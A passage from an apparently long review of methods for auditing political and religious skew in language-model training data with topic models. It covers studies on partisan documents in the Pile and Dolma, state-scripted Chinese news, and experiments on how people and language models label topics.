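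Some of the differences may come from how the documents were labelled. The prompt told the classifier to look for partisan terms, such as "death tax" on the right and "estate tax" on the left. Ceron and colleagues chose the prompt using news articles labelled by people who had been told to consider which issues an article covered. A page about gun rights might therefore count as right-leaning partly because of its subject. If so, the selection of documents helped to put guns among the right-wing topics, a bit like football in Waseem and Hovy's tweets.

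Documents that share a topic can also disagree about it, and topic words such as "climate", "warming" and "carbon" don't show which position a document takes. In the Pile, the topic that begins with "climate" is among the 20 most common in both left-leaning and right-leaning documents. Ceron and colleagues separately had a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judge whether each of these documents supported or opposed eight kinds of policy. In the Pile, 1,061 documents supported more environmental protection and 313 opposed it.

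### Similar topics, unequal numbers

The overlap between two lists of topics does not measure how many documents each side has. Left- and right-leaning documents share 15 of their 20 most common topics in both the SFT data and the Pile, but left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by 6.28 to 1 in the SFT data and by 2.55 to 1 in the Pile. The distinction between association skew and frequency skew therefore applies to political leanings as well as pronouns.

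Sampling removed most of the difference in number between left- and right-leaning documents before topic modeling. Dolma3, Dolmino3 and the Pile each had enough documents to supply 3,000 from either side. RefinedWeb had 2,676 right-leaning documents, so its sample had at most 1.12 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, compared with 2.27 before sampling. The two post-training datasets had 523 and 941 right-leaning documents, so their samples remained unequal, but ranking the topics separately for each side removed that difference. Equal samples are sensible for comparing themes, because the rarer side would otherwise have little influence on the topics, but they cannot be used to compare how many documents each side has in the training data.

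A "right-only" topic may contain more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, because Dolma3 has 18,196 left-leaning documents and 10,260 right-leaning ones. For example, if Christianity were the subject of 3 per cent of the right-leaning documents and 2 per cent of the left-leaning ones, it could rank in the top 20 topics only on the right, even though it would be the subject of about 308 right-leaning documents and 364 left-leaning ones.

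RefinedWeb and the DPO data seem to be the most extreme example of left- and right-leaning documents sharing topics. According to Ceron and colleagues, both sides have the same 20 most common topics in each dataset, although left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by 2.27 to 1 in RefinedWeb and 4.46 to 1 in the DPO data.

This result is doubtful because the paper's table gives the same 20 common topics for RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages, as for the DPO data, a collection of chatbot answers. These are also the first 20, in numerical order, of the 30 topics whose keywords the paper lists, which would be a remarkable coincidence if they had been ranked by frequency. A mistake in preparing the table seems more likely, so these two rows shouldn't count as evidence until someone has recalculated them. The comparison between the SFT data and the Pile doesn't depend on them.

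### "God", "user" and "assistant"

"God" is the top word in two of the 60 topics. In one, it is followed by "jesus", "christ", "church" and "bible", so the topic is clearly about Christianity. This topic is among the most common only on the right in Dolma3, Dolmino3 and the Pile, but on both sides in the SFT data. In the other, "god" is followed by "people", "life", "like", "just", "time" and "world". That topic is common on both sides in every dataset, and might contain personal reflections on faith, fiction, or conversations in which people say "oh my god".

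An auditor who labelled both topics "religion" would conclude that the two sides write about religion equally often, while one who looked only at the first might conclude that religion is a right-wing topic. Neither conclusion is safe until someone reads documents from the second topic. Few words in the lists refer to other faiths. "Jewish" and "jews" appear in a topic about Israel, Gaza and Barack Obama, and no word for Muslims, Hindus or Buddhists appears in any of the 30 published lists, though each list has only about a dozen words. The corpora surely discuss these groups, but none has a visible topic of its own.

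Three other topics contain words that come from the format of chatbot data. One begins with "request", "assistant" and "user" and continues with "harmful", "stereotypes" and "respectful". It looks like a collection of polite refusals to write something offensive. Such a document contains both a user's request and an assistant's reply, which may lean in opposite directions. The DPO data also pairs two answers, and the model learns to avoid one of them. A count of left-leaning documents therefore doesn't show which views the training rewards.

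The same topic is among the most common on both sides in the Pile. This is odd because one of its top words is "tulu_v3", apparently a tag from Tülu 3, a post-training collection that didn't exist when the Pile came out. The probable explanation is that BERTopic picks a topic's top words from all its documents together, whichever dataset they come from. It could have grouped Pile documents about prejudice and respect with chatbot data because their meanings are similar, then drawn the top words from the chatbot data. Applying Schmidt's check here, by listing the top words separately for each dataset, would show whether this is right.

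### The documents marked neutral

Nearly all the documents counted as neutral, so Ceron and colleagues used a second topic model to see what was in them. They took 5,000 neutral documents from each dataset and fitted LDA with 100 topics to the combined 30,000. GPT-5.4 mini then named each topic from its top words and ten of its most typical documents. The largest topics were "Casual Conversation Replies", "Python List Processing" and "Arithmetic Problem Solving", and the researchers concluded that the neutral documents are largely non-political.

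The evidence mostly supports the neutral labels. However, the topic "Government and Elections" contains 658 documents, or 2.2 per cent of the sample. If the neutral documents in Dolma3 have a similar mix of topics, about 2 per cent of the whole corpus is about government but labelled neutral, which is nearly as much as the right-leaning share. Some of these documents may be factual, but others could be among the left-leaning texts that the classifier tends to miss.

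The topic names need checking. The fourth-largest topic is named "Labor and Childbirth Scenes", but its top words are "like", "just", "eyes", "said", "hand", "head" and "face", which could come from almost any novel.

### The first topic analysis of the Pile

In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) described a collection of 22 datasets, including web pages, books, court opinions and scientific papers. They fitted a separate 16-topic LDA model to the English text in a small random portion of each dataset, mainly to find out which subjects ordinary web pages lack. The web-page component had topics labelled "Politics", "Education" and "Sports", but hardly anything on programming, logic, physics or law.

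One component, OpenWebText2, consists of web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. Its topics included "US Politics" and "US Religion". These labels show that the pages cover politics and religion, but not which party or religion they discuss, or how they discuss it.

The method failed completely in other components. All 16 topics in Books3, a large collection of books, are labelled "Unknown", as are all those in Project Gutenberg, BookCorpus2 and a set of film subtitles. These four make up about a sixth of the Pile by weight, and readers can't learn anything from the labels about the politics or religion in them. Document length may be one reason. The average document in Books3 is about 140 times as long as one in OpenWebText2, and a bag of words for a whole book mixes everything that happens in it. Splitting the books into chapters or passages, as Dahllöf and Berglund did with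 Swedish novels, might have produced clearer topics.

Gao and colleagues looked for bias with a different method, counting the adjectives and adverbs that appear in the same sentence as the name of a religious group. "Radical" was strongly associated with "muslim", and "rational" with "atheist". They warned that such counts can mislead, since "religious" tops the list for "atheist", probably because people use both words in arguments about belief. The top word for "christian" is "adrian", which suggests that the count also included people named Christian. Still, unlike a topic labelled "US Religion", the counts link a description to a particular group.

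### Fixed categories, web addresses and copied text

More recent studies of large corpora often use predefined topics instead of letting an algorithm choose them. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) drew up 24 subject categories by hand, including "Politics" and "Religion". They used a large language model to label a sample of web pages, then trained a much smaller model on those labels and used it to sort a corpus of 200 billion tokens. Fixed categories have the same meaning in every corpus, so an auditor can compare the share of religious pages in two datasets, which is difficult with topics fitted separately to each. But the scheme can't reveal a theme its designers left out, and it puts both sides of a political argument into "Politics".

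Wettig and colleagues found that filters meant to select high-quality text change the mix of subjects. A developer who uses such a filter could therefore alter the amount of political or religious text in a corpus without intending to.

*FineWeb2* (2025) describes a corpus that covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. In about 70 per cent of them, more than half of the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia, and mostly the Bible. Counting domain names was enough to find this religious skew, which is far larger than any in the English datasets. The skew also affects any topic model fitted to these languages. If a topic linked women with obedience, the first thing to check would be whether the link came from translations of scripture rather than from what speakers of the language write today.

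Text written for a government is harder to spot because it spreads to ordinary websites. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) took about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for long word sequences from these articles and found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent, depending on the keyword. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so searching by web address would have missed most of them.

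A topic model would probably have missed the scripted articles, because it would group a scripted article about a party congress with independent articles about the same congress, which use much the same vocabulary. Matching training text against scripted articles works only if the auditor has the original texts. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), an open dataset of 118 million state media articles, could let auditors run similar searches for text from many other governments.

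### From the corpus to the model

Ceron and colleagues' third measurement compares the data with the models. For each of the eight kinds of policy, they scored a dataset by the number of supporting documents S and opposing documents O:

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

The score runs from −1, when every document that takes a position is opposed, to 1, when every one is in favour. For environmental protection in the Pile, it is (1,061 − 313) / 1,374, or 0.54. To score the models, the researchers used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They gave each model every statement in 72 wordings, repeating each wording 30 times, and measured how consistently the model agreed or disagreed.

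They then calculated the correlation between the eight scores for each model and the eight for its training data. The correlation averaged 0.88 over seven pairs of model and dataset, where 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly. It was highest, at 0.96, for the SFT data. For the Pile and Pythia, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to the many invalid answers Pythia gave.

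This result comes from the stance scores rather than the topic model. The scores depend on a language model's judgement of each document, and would be the same if nobody had sorted the documents into 60 topics. Ceron and colleagues point out that the result doesn't show that the data caused the models' opinions. Each correlation is based on only eight points, and five of the seven pairs involve versions of the same model.

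The four pre-training datasets have almost the same pattern of stances, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them. The stances of a model trained on one would therefore probably correlate well with those in the other three, even if it wasn't trained on them. The post-training data also lean the same way on every issue, so correlations between a model's stances and its training data can't show which stage of training matters more.

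*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares the political opinions of language models with those of survey respondents and those in training data. Xu and colleagues used keywords to find documents about 32 US Supreme Court cases in five corpora, and had a language model rate how far each document supported the court's decision. The opinions of two versions of OLMo correlated with those in Dolma, the corpus they were trained on, at 0.57 and 0.63. But most of the other models' opinions correlated with Dolma too, including those of GPT-4o, whose training data are secret. Llama 3's opinions correlated with a version of its training data at 0.53 and with the opinions of Democratic voters at 0.48, and the difference was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that correlations alone are not enough to show what a model's opinions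 are closest to.

*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined 15 political topics in C4, another web corpus. It found a clear lean to the left on social issues such as abortion and gender equality, but a fairly even balance on economic ones. Ceron and colleagues found less balance in the Pile, where 611 documents favoured free-market economic policy and 1,680 opposed it. The two corpora may really differ, but the studies also used different lists of issues and different methods of judging documents. The skew on social issues is better supported than the one on economic issues, because both studies found it.

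An experiment gives stronger evidence that the text itself changes a model. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, an older open model that had been trained on little Chinese text, and continued its pre-training on either Chinese news scripted by the state, other news from Chinese state-controlled media, or a random selection of Chinese text from CulturaX. They then asked each version about China's leaders and institutions. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable to the government, but scripted news had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave a more favourable answer in Chinese than the original nearly 80 per cent of the time.

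The researchers matched the second kind of news to the first by topic and date, so a topic model might have found no difference between the two sets of articles. Yet the two sets changed the language model by different amounts because they presented their subjects differently.

The effect may not be the same size in commercial models, which are trained on far more Chinese text and go through different post-training. Indirect evidence suggests that those models were trained on the same material. When the researchers gave several of them the first half of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media, the models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases. Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the test with newer models and found substantially higher rates.

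No comparable experiment on religion links a corpus to a model. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) tested 20 models on questions about religious conversion, and every model favoured some conversions over others. Different models favoured different religions, which the study interprets as a sign that post-training shapes the answers beyond what training data alone would predict. That is plausible, but the developers also used different pre-training data, most of it undisclosed. Separating the two explanations would require models that share either pre-training or post-training data and differ in the other, or at least a comparison of the same model before and after post-training.

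### Legal duties to examine training data

The European Union's AI Act includes a duty to look for bias, which Görge and colleagues connect to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The charter forbids discrimination on grounds that include "religion or belief" and "political or any other opinion", so political and religious skews are a legal matter as well as a scientific one.

Görge and colleagues used word lists to count references to five religions, as they did for gender and age. Political opinion is harder to check because writers seldom label their conservative articles as conservative. An auditor needs either human readers or a classifier like Ceron and colleagues', which makes errors.

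The choice of measure also affects what a developer would report. From the same SFT data, a developer could truthfully report either that left-leaning and right-leaning documents share three-quarters of their main topics or that one side's documents outnumber the other's by six to one.

It is not obvious what developers should do about a skew in training data. Ceron and colleagues want developers to document what their data contain, so that others can trace a model's behaviour to the data. They don't recommend equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents, since giving every opinion the same space could mean including defences of Nazism. Xu and colleagues go beyond documentation and call for laws that require independent audits of how developers select their data.

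## Experiments with people who interpret and label topics

A bad label can hide a bias in the corpus or suggest one that isn't there. Several experiments in which people judged topics and labels show that labelling depends heavily on what the labeller reads and who the labeller is.

### What a labeller has to go on

Some labellers see only the top words, while others also read typical documents, which can make a large difference. In one survey on immigration, two topics shared five of their ten top words, including "deport" and "illeg" (the software had cut words down to their stems). The researchers labelled one "Crime, small amount of jail time, then deportation" and the other "No prison, deportation". Hingmire, Li and colleagues (*Objectifying the Subjective*, 2025) cite this pair as a warning against interpreting topics from their top words alone.

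Research teams also differ in how many people label the topics and how they settle disagreements. In Davidson and Bhattacharya's study of abusive tweets, two labellers discussed the topics until they agreed on labels, and left seven topics unnamed. In *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*, Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021) had team members label 100 topics separately, then kept 20 of the topics they agreed on most. Dropping the difficult topics makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it could also remove evidence an auditor would want, since people may disagree about a topic because the corpus portrays a group in conflicting ways.

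Choosing labels by vote can favor ones that are too specific. When Ying and colleagues asked crowd workers (people paid for small online tasks) to pick the best label for a document, the workers tended to prefer specific labels even for broad topics.

### Word intrusion and coherence scores

Before asking what a topic means, researchers can check whether its top words have anything in common. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) devised a test for this called word intrusion. They took the five most probable words of a topic and added an intruder, a word that is improbable in that topic but probable in another. They shuffled the six words and asked people which one didn't belong. In "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig", "cow", almost everyone picks "apple". If the five topic words have nothing in common, people have to guess, and one in six will find the intruder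 by luck.

A topic's score, called model precision, is the share of people who find the intruder. Chang and colleagues had eight people judge each item. In one newspaper topic about politics, seven of the eight chose "taxis", one of the topic's own words. The researchers compared three types of topic model, and the type that was generally best at predicting the words of unseen documents had the worst precision. A model that fits the text well may therefore still produce topics that people don't understand.

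Because such tests take time and money, developers usually rely on automatic coherence scores. The most common is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how often two words appear near each other compared with what chance would produce:

NPMI(a,b) = log( p(a,b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ) / −log p(a,b)

Here p(a) is the share of short passages, often ten words long, that contain word a, and p(a,b) is the share that contain both a and b. The passages come from a reference corpus, such as Wikipedia. A topic's score combines the values for all pairs of its top words.

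An item from *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) shows how the two methods relate. Its words are "painting", "paintings", "casualties", "painter", "literary" and "poems", and the intruder is "casualties". Suppose that "painting", "painter" and "casualties" each occur in one passage in 1,000. By chance, any two of them would occur together in one passage in a million. If "painting" and "painter" occur together in one passage in 10,000, which is 100 times as often, their NPMI is log 100 / log 10,000, or 0.5. If "painting" and "casualties" occur together only as often as expected by chance, their NPMI is 0.

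Neither method measures how a text portrays anyone. A topic that contains "muslim" and "terrorist" will have a high NPMI if the words often appear together in the reference corpus, whether its writers assert a connection or reject it. Similarly, a person who associates women with housework may find it easier to see "she", "kitchen" and "laundry" as a group, so a topic can seem coherent because it matches a stereotype.

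### When people and scores disagree

Hoyle and colleagues reviewed 40 papers that introduced topic models based on neural networks. All 40 claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, but none had tested the claim systematically on people. They then compared LDA with two neural models, using articles from the *New York Times* and Wikipedia. At least 15 crowd workers judged each topic, either by word intrusion or by rating how related its words were on a three-point scale.

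One of the neural models clearly scored best on NPMI. Human judgements were more mixed, with that model doing better on word intrusion and LDA doing better on the ratings. Across individual topics, the correlation between NPMI and human judgement ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the task and the reference corpus. Hoyle and colleagues also drew pairs of random sets of topics and treated the two sets in each pair as the outputs of competing models. When an automatic score differed significantly between the sets, people saw no meaningful difference in 19 to 48 per cent of cases.

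Some of the disagreement comes from unfamiliar words. People knew the words in over 90 per cent of LDA's topics but only 70 per cent of the winning neural model's. Other topics made sense only to someone who knew the source. One newspaper topic included "condolences", "heartfelt", "esteemed" and "board_of_directors", which are typical of paid death notices. Its NPMI was high, at 0.38, but only 23 per cent of people found the intruder, barely better than guessing. An auditor who discarded every topic that failed word intrusion would lose this one and whatever it might show about whose deaths the newspaper records.

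The mismatch between coherence scores and human judgement can be worse in a specialised corpus. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) applied six topic-modelling methods to 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals and tested the topics on ten philosophy undergraduates, who knew the field. Top2Vec had the highest coherence scores (by a measure related to NPMI), but the students found its intruders only 69 per cent of the time, the lowest rate of the six methods. They had the most success with BERTopic, at 90 per cent, although it had the second-lowest coherence.

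Part of that gap might come from the choice of intruders, since a word close in meaning to the topic is harder to spot. Prouteau and colleagues adjusted for this afterwards, and the ranking of the methods didn't change. The margins of error are wide because the study used five students per item and only a sample of topics from each model, so it is better evidence against trusting coherence scores than for preferring BERTopic.

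A model can also produce topics that are coherent but hard to tell apart. To test for this, Prouteau and colleagues introduced "topic word mixing". The students saw eight words, which were either the top eight from one topic or the top four from each of two similar topics, and had to say whether the words came from one topic or two. In the mixed sets, bold type marked the words from one of the topics, so the students didn't have to sort them. Top2Vec did best on this task, but the students agreed with one another much less than on word intrusion, with a kappa of 0.27 compared with 0.69 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement).

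Word mixing would be useful in an audit that compares topics. If readers can't distinguish a topic labelled "women's health" from one labelled "family", an apparent rise in the first and fall in the second may only reflect how the model happened to divide words between them.

### Testing whether a label fits

Word intrusion and word mixing test a topic's words but not the name a researcher gives the topic. To see how political scientists justify these names, Ying and colleagues found 20 articles that used topic models in three leading journals between January 2018 and January 2021. Nineteen printed word lists for at least some topics, and 11 of those offered no other evidence of what the topics meant. Four articles reported a measure of statistical fit, and five included a check designed for the study, such as comparing a topic with outside events. The political scientists may also have read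 many documents, but Ying and colleagues didn't count this because readers can't inspect it.

Ying and colleagues then designed tests that any researcher could pay crowd workers to take, typically for $20 to $60 per 500 questions. They fitted a structural topic model with 100 topics to 163,642 Facebook posts by US senators and chose ten topics on domestic policy and ten on military and foreign affairs. Members of the team wrote "careful" labels after reading each topic's top words and 50 typical posts. Research assistants wrote "cursory" labels from the top words alone. For several topics, the two labels differ in ways that would matter to an audit.

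| Careful label | Cursory label |
|---|---|
| Equal Pay for Women | Working Class |
| Healthcare/Reproductive Rights | Planned Parenthood |
| Military Sexual Assault | Military Affairs |
| Terrorism | Islamic Extremists |

Someone who used the cursory labels would miss that two of these topics concern the treatment of women, and might report that senators often write about Muslims as extremists. A topic's top ten words don't always show what it is about. Those of the "Healthcare/Reproductive Rights" topic include "health", "affordable" and "medicaid" but nothing about reproduction. As Ying and colleagues point out, a finding that female legislators talk more about health care is quite different from a finding that they talk more about reproductive rights.

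Two tasks tested the labels. In the "label intrusion" task, workers saw a post with four labels, three for the domestic topics with the largest shares of the post and one for another topic, and had to find the odd one out. In the "optimal label" task, workers had to choose the best of four labels. Guessing would give 25 per cent correct in both tasks.

| Task and wrong labels on offer | Careful labels | Cursory labels |
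|---|---|---|
| Find the intruder, from another domestic topic | 70.3% | 49.0% |
| Find the intruder, from a military or foreign topic | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Choose the best label; the other three are domestic | 78.8% | 71.7% |
| Choose the best label; the other three are military or foreign | 96.4% | 91.8% |

The careful labels did better than the cursory ones when the alternatives were similar, but the two did equally well when the intruder came from a distant subject. A high score therefore means little unless the wrong answers are plausible. The 70.3 per cent is also hard to interpret, because a short Facebook post may not be about three different topics. Ying and colleagues set no pass mark, and they warn that scores from different collections may not be comparable.

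The tests did not show whether "Terrorism" or "Islamic Extremists" is the better label. All the posts were about domestic policy, so the military and foreign labels appeared only as wrong answers. Even with a post about a bombing, workers would probably choose "Islamic Extremists" if the alternatives were "Farm Bill", "Banking" and "Veterans". To test that label, an auditor should offer both names for the topic in the same question and include posts about attackers who weren't Muslim. Ying and colleagues did compare labels directly once. Another coder read the words and posts without knowing who had written which label, and preferred the careful label for 19 of the 20 topics.

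### Fourteen readings of the same Senate speeches

Hingmire and colleagues studied how people come up with topic labels. They fitted LDA with 50 topics to each of three collections: research papers on computational linguistics, US Senate speeches from 2015 to 2017, and posts about software design on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. They chose five topics from each collection. Twelve people with experience of language research labelled the topics from papers, 14 people in the United States labelled those from speeches, and ten people with experience of software design labelled those from posts.

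Participants saw a topic's 25 most probable words in order, but no documents. They wrote a label, explained their reasoning and rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with ten statements. The statements covered, for example, whether the words had a connected meaning, whether the topic should be split, whether the participant needed to see documents, and whether other people would interpret the words the same way.

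Some topics were easy to label. Thirteen of the 14 readers gave the Senate topic about students a label related to loans or financial aid. The readers' labels for the topics that mentioned religion and women varied much more.

| Some of the topic's top words | Labels that name religion or women | Other labels |
|---|---|---|
| "freedom", "religious", "american", "cuba", "war" | 7 of 14, including "Religious freedom in the United States" and "Freedom of religion in Cuba" | "Spanish-American War", "American Greatness", "International influence", "Random" |
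| "women", "rights", "equal", "housing", "voting", "black" | 6 of 14, including "Women's rights" and "Feminist Movement" | "Civil rights", "American Human Rights", "equal rights in the workplace" |

Depending on which of these people an auditor hired, the auditor could have reported that the Senate discussed religious liberty at home, religious liberty in Cuba, or no religious subject. In the second topic, "women" is the most probable word, but eight of the 14 labels don't mention women. "Black" is also among the top words, but only one label mentions minorities. A label can also fail to show how a person read the words. One participant explained that the first few words were about equality between women and men, but wrote only "Equal Rights".

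A third topic combined "zika", "ebola" and "virus" with "abortion", "pregnant" and "planned parenthood". One reader labelled it "African Aid", reasoning that these words pointed to medical and social problems in Africa. Hingmire and colleagues treat this label as a stereotype that the reader brought to the list, since no African country appears in it. Another reader saw two groups of words, women's health care and international disease. But in 2016 senators argued over whether emergency money for Zika could go to Planned Parenthood clinics, so many of the words may come from that single dispute. Reading a few of the speeches would probably have shown whether they did.

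The ratings also varied. Hingmire and colleagues measured their reliability on a scale where 1 is perfect. The topic about students scored 0.96, the one about women 0.83 and the one about religion and Cuba 0.45, the lowest of all 15 topics. These scores are for the average of 14 people's ratings, which is much more reliable than any one person's. By the standard conversion formula, the reliability of a single reader would be about 0.63 for students, 0.26 for women and 0.06 for religion and Cuba. The scores also cover only the ratings of the ten statements, not the labels, so a "good" score of 0.83 is compatible with the variety of labels in the table.

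### Anchoring on prominent words

Hingmire and colleagues explain these differences with the psychological theory of anchoring and adjustment. A reader first notices a few words that stand out because they are familiar, recently in the news or near the top of the list. These suggest an initial interpretation, the anchor. The reader then tries to fit the other words to it, and stops once the result seems plausible. The adjustment is often too small, so the final label stays close to the anchor.

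For example, one reader of the religion topic started from the top two words, "religious" and "freedom", then used "government" and "american" to arrive at "Religious Freedom in American Government". This reader wondered whether "cuba" belonged in the topic. Another reader started from "cuban", "war" and "freedom", which suggested the Spanish-American War, and thought the words about faith didn't fit.

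Current events can also anchor the labels people choose. Participants knew that the speeches dated from 2015 to 2017, but one labelled a topic on foreign relations "Assistance" because of American aid to Ukraine since Russia's war began. Fighting in eastern Ukraine had already started in 2014, so the speeches may well have mentioned aid, but people can choose a roughly correct label for reasons unrelated to the corpus.

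If the theory is correct, the choice of ranking score affects how people label a topic, because a ranking that puts "minister" above "she" would give readers a different anchor from one that puts "she" first. The study did not test this directly. Participants gave varied answers when asked whether a different order would change their interpretation, and they may not know whether it would. A firmer test would be to show two groups the same 25 words in different orders and compare their labels.

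The study was also limited to 36 participants and 15 topics that the researchers picked, and one researcher analysed all the explanations. Most of the Senate readers came from an online panel and were not experts on Congress. Participants saw no documents, so the results show how far labels diverge when people have only the words, and probably overstate how far careful labellers would disagree.

### Whether a topic has a right label

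Ying and colleagues believe that researchers can and should test labels against documents. They accept that "many possible labels would accurately describe the contents of a topic", and their tests are meant to separate those labels from ones that don't fit. Hingmire and colleagues focus more on the reader. They argue that people with different knowledge and experience can reasonably interpret a topic differently, so disagreement doesn't make a topic bad. They want researchers to publish a "Topic Card" for each topic that gives the labeller's background and reasoning, the purpose of the analysis, and how far the results depend on the label.

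The two approaches help with different problems in labeling the topic about women. An auditor following Ying and colleagues would show people the speeches in which the topic is strongest and offer "Women's rights", "Civil rights" and "Voting rights" as labels. If a third of the speeches were about housing discrimination against Black families, "Women's rights" would be too narrow. But a speech about equal pay fits both "Women's rights" and "Civil rights", and a vote can't show which label is correct. That depends on whether the auditor wants to measure attention to women or to discrimination. The auditor would record that choice in a Topic Card, and could report whether the finding changes under the other label.

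Crowd workers can also approve a label because they share a prejudice. If most of them associate terrorism with Islam, they may accept "Islamic Extremists" as a label for posts that never mention a religion. Reporting who the workers were, as Hingmire and colleagues recommend for labellers, would help readers judge this risk. Asking workers to point to the words in the post that justify the label would reduce it.

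In *Topic models do not model topics* (2021), Shadrova doubts that the patterns people name are really there, and argues that interpreting topics invites apophenia (seeing meaningful patterns in random material) and confirmation bias (favouring patterns that match existing beliefs). Researchers commonly try different numbers of topics until the results seem clear. Someone who expects a corpus to link Islam with violence might keep changing the number until a topic contains both.

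Shadrova also points out that people base a topic's label on about ten words and ignore those that don't fit, while the model calculates prevalence from every word it assigned to the topic. In Shadrova's example, nine of the top ten words are about news media and the tenth is "cat". A reader would label the topic "media", though its share of the corpus might include passages about cat food. Similarly, if the Senate topic were labeled "Religious freedom", every mention of Cuba that the model assigned to it would count as talk about religion.

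The evidence on apophenia is mixed. Hoyle and colleagues included 16 topics made of random words in their rating task, and people recognised them as bad. People can therefore reject random lists, at least when asked whether the words are related. Asking for a label may encourage them to find a connection, and a list in which most of the words fit is harder to reject than a random one. One of Hingmire and colleagues' participants labelled the religion topic "Random", but the other 13 found a subject in it.

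Auditors can limit confirmation bias by writing down which associations they expect before they fit the model, and by reporting every number of topics they tried. They can also have the topics labelled by people who don't know what the auditors are looking for. When a label is striking, auditors should search for documents that contradict it.

### Labels written by language models

Some researchers now leave labelling to a language model, which costs little and can cover hundreds of topics, but recent evidence gives reasons to check the labels. For example, GPT-5.4 mini gave Ceron and colleagues the doubtful label "Labor and Childbirth Scenes" even though it had ten typical documents to read. The label may fit those ten documents but not the rest of the topic. In a gender audit, it would create a theme about childbirth that the topic's word list doesn't support.

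Hingmire and colleagues' sample Topic Card contains an example of the opposite error. The topic's words include "shared", "subtask", "semeval" (a series of competitions for language software), "hindi" and "tamil". ChatGPT labelled it "Natural Language Processing Competition" and, when asked for an intruder, chose "hindi". The card's fictional author, who comes from India, calls the topic "Shared Tasks for NLP in Indian Languages". ChatGPT's label is accurate, but an auditor looking for the treatment of Indian languages would pass over it. This single example does not show how often models leave out a group.

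The same study also asked an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to rate how related each topic's words were on a three-point scale. It gave the topic about religion and Cuba the highest rating in all five attempts, though people's ratings were least reliable for this topic. The model's consistency was therefore no guide to whether people would agree. Without a description of the corpus, the model gave the student loan topic an average of only 2.2. Across the 15 topics, its ratings did not correlate significantly with people's answers to any of the ten statements. Newer models may do better, and rating words is a different task from naming a topic.

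The tests that Ying and colleagues designed for human labels would work equally well for labels from a language model. An auditor could take the model's label and one from a person who had read 50 documents, and ask people to choose between them for documents the model hadn't seen. Publishing the prompt would also help, as Hingmire and colleagues suggest, because asking for "a short, neutral label" could alone turn "Violence against gay and bisexual men" into "Crime".

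## Topics compared with human reading and with other measures

A label can fit a topic's top words and most typical documents even when the model wrongly assigns the topic to other documents. This matters whenever an auditor reports a number, such as the share of a corpus that is about religion. Ying and colleagues had crowd workers judge the labels. A stricter check is to compare the model's decisions with those of people who have read a sample of the documents, as Ceron and colleagues did for their political-leaning classifier.

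### Survey answers about meaning in life

In 2018, Pew Research Center studied what Americans wrote when a survey asked what gives their lives meaning. Religion was one of the themes. The researchers hoped a topic model would sort all the answers by theme, so that they would only have to read a sample. They used CorEx, which lets researchers attach "anchor words" to a topic, much like the seed words in seeded LDA. They trained two models and adjusted the anchor words until the topics looked coherent, which gave them 92 topics worth testing.

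| Test | Topics that failed | Topics left |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher reads a small set of answers for each topic | 61 | 31 |
| Two researchers separately code 100 random answers for each topic | 7 | 24 |
| The model's decisions compared with the researchers' | 6 | 18 |

In the first test, a topic about politics and the state of the world failed because some people used the word "world" to complain about society, while others wanted to "travel the world". The model counted the travellers when "world" was an anchor word and missed many of the complaints when it wasn't, so the researchers had to narrow the topic to politics. Another topic proved useful even though it consisted of little more than "health" and "healthy". Pew Research Center found that few people wrote about health without using one of those words, and that people with medical problems usually chose more specific terms,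 such as "surgery". Reading the responses therefore justified the label "being in good health", which was more precise than the word list alone could support.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which shows how far two sets of decisions agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If a theme occurs in 10 per cent of answers, a model that never finds it still agrees with human readers on 90 per cent of them. The agreement expected by chance is also 90 per cent, so the model's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0. The researchers required a kappa of at least 0.7.

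Pew Research Center's *Are topic models reliable or useful?* also tested a simpler method, which counted an answer as a match if it contained any of a topic's anchor words. This method reached the required kappa for 23 of the 24 topics, compared with 18 for the models. The two methods gave identical results for 14 topics, apparently because the models had learned nothing beyond the anchor words. The models did worse on nine of the other ten, with an average kappa of 0.79 against 0.91 for the keywords, and slightly better on one (0.96 against 0.94). They often picked up words with several meanings, and sometimes ignored important anchor words such as "kids" and "children".

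The comparison is a little unfair to topic models, because the researchers had used them to build the keyword lists. Pew Research Center concludes that topic models are useful for exploring a text and suggesting words, but not well suited to classifying documents. The researchers later returned to some of the themes they had abandoned and used keywords to expand the final analysis from 23 topics to 30.

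Keywords may work less well on a training corpus. In a short answer about the meaning of life, "church" almost always refers to religion, but in a long news article it may be part of an address. Pew's researchers accept that topic models might perform better on longer documents or larger datasets. An auditor could still use a topic model to find unexpected themes and then count them with keywords, if people check the counts against a sample.

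### Close reading and quick labels

Pew's researchers wrote a description first and then checked whether the answers matched it, whereas Gillings and Hardie (2022), in *The interpretation of topic models for scholarly analysis*, asked whether reading the texts would lead to a different label. They used MALLET, a popular program for LDA, to fit two models to a test corpus, one with stop words and one without. They then labelled the topics both by "eyeballing", a quick and largely unsystematic look at the top words, and by closely reading samples from across the corpus.

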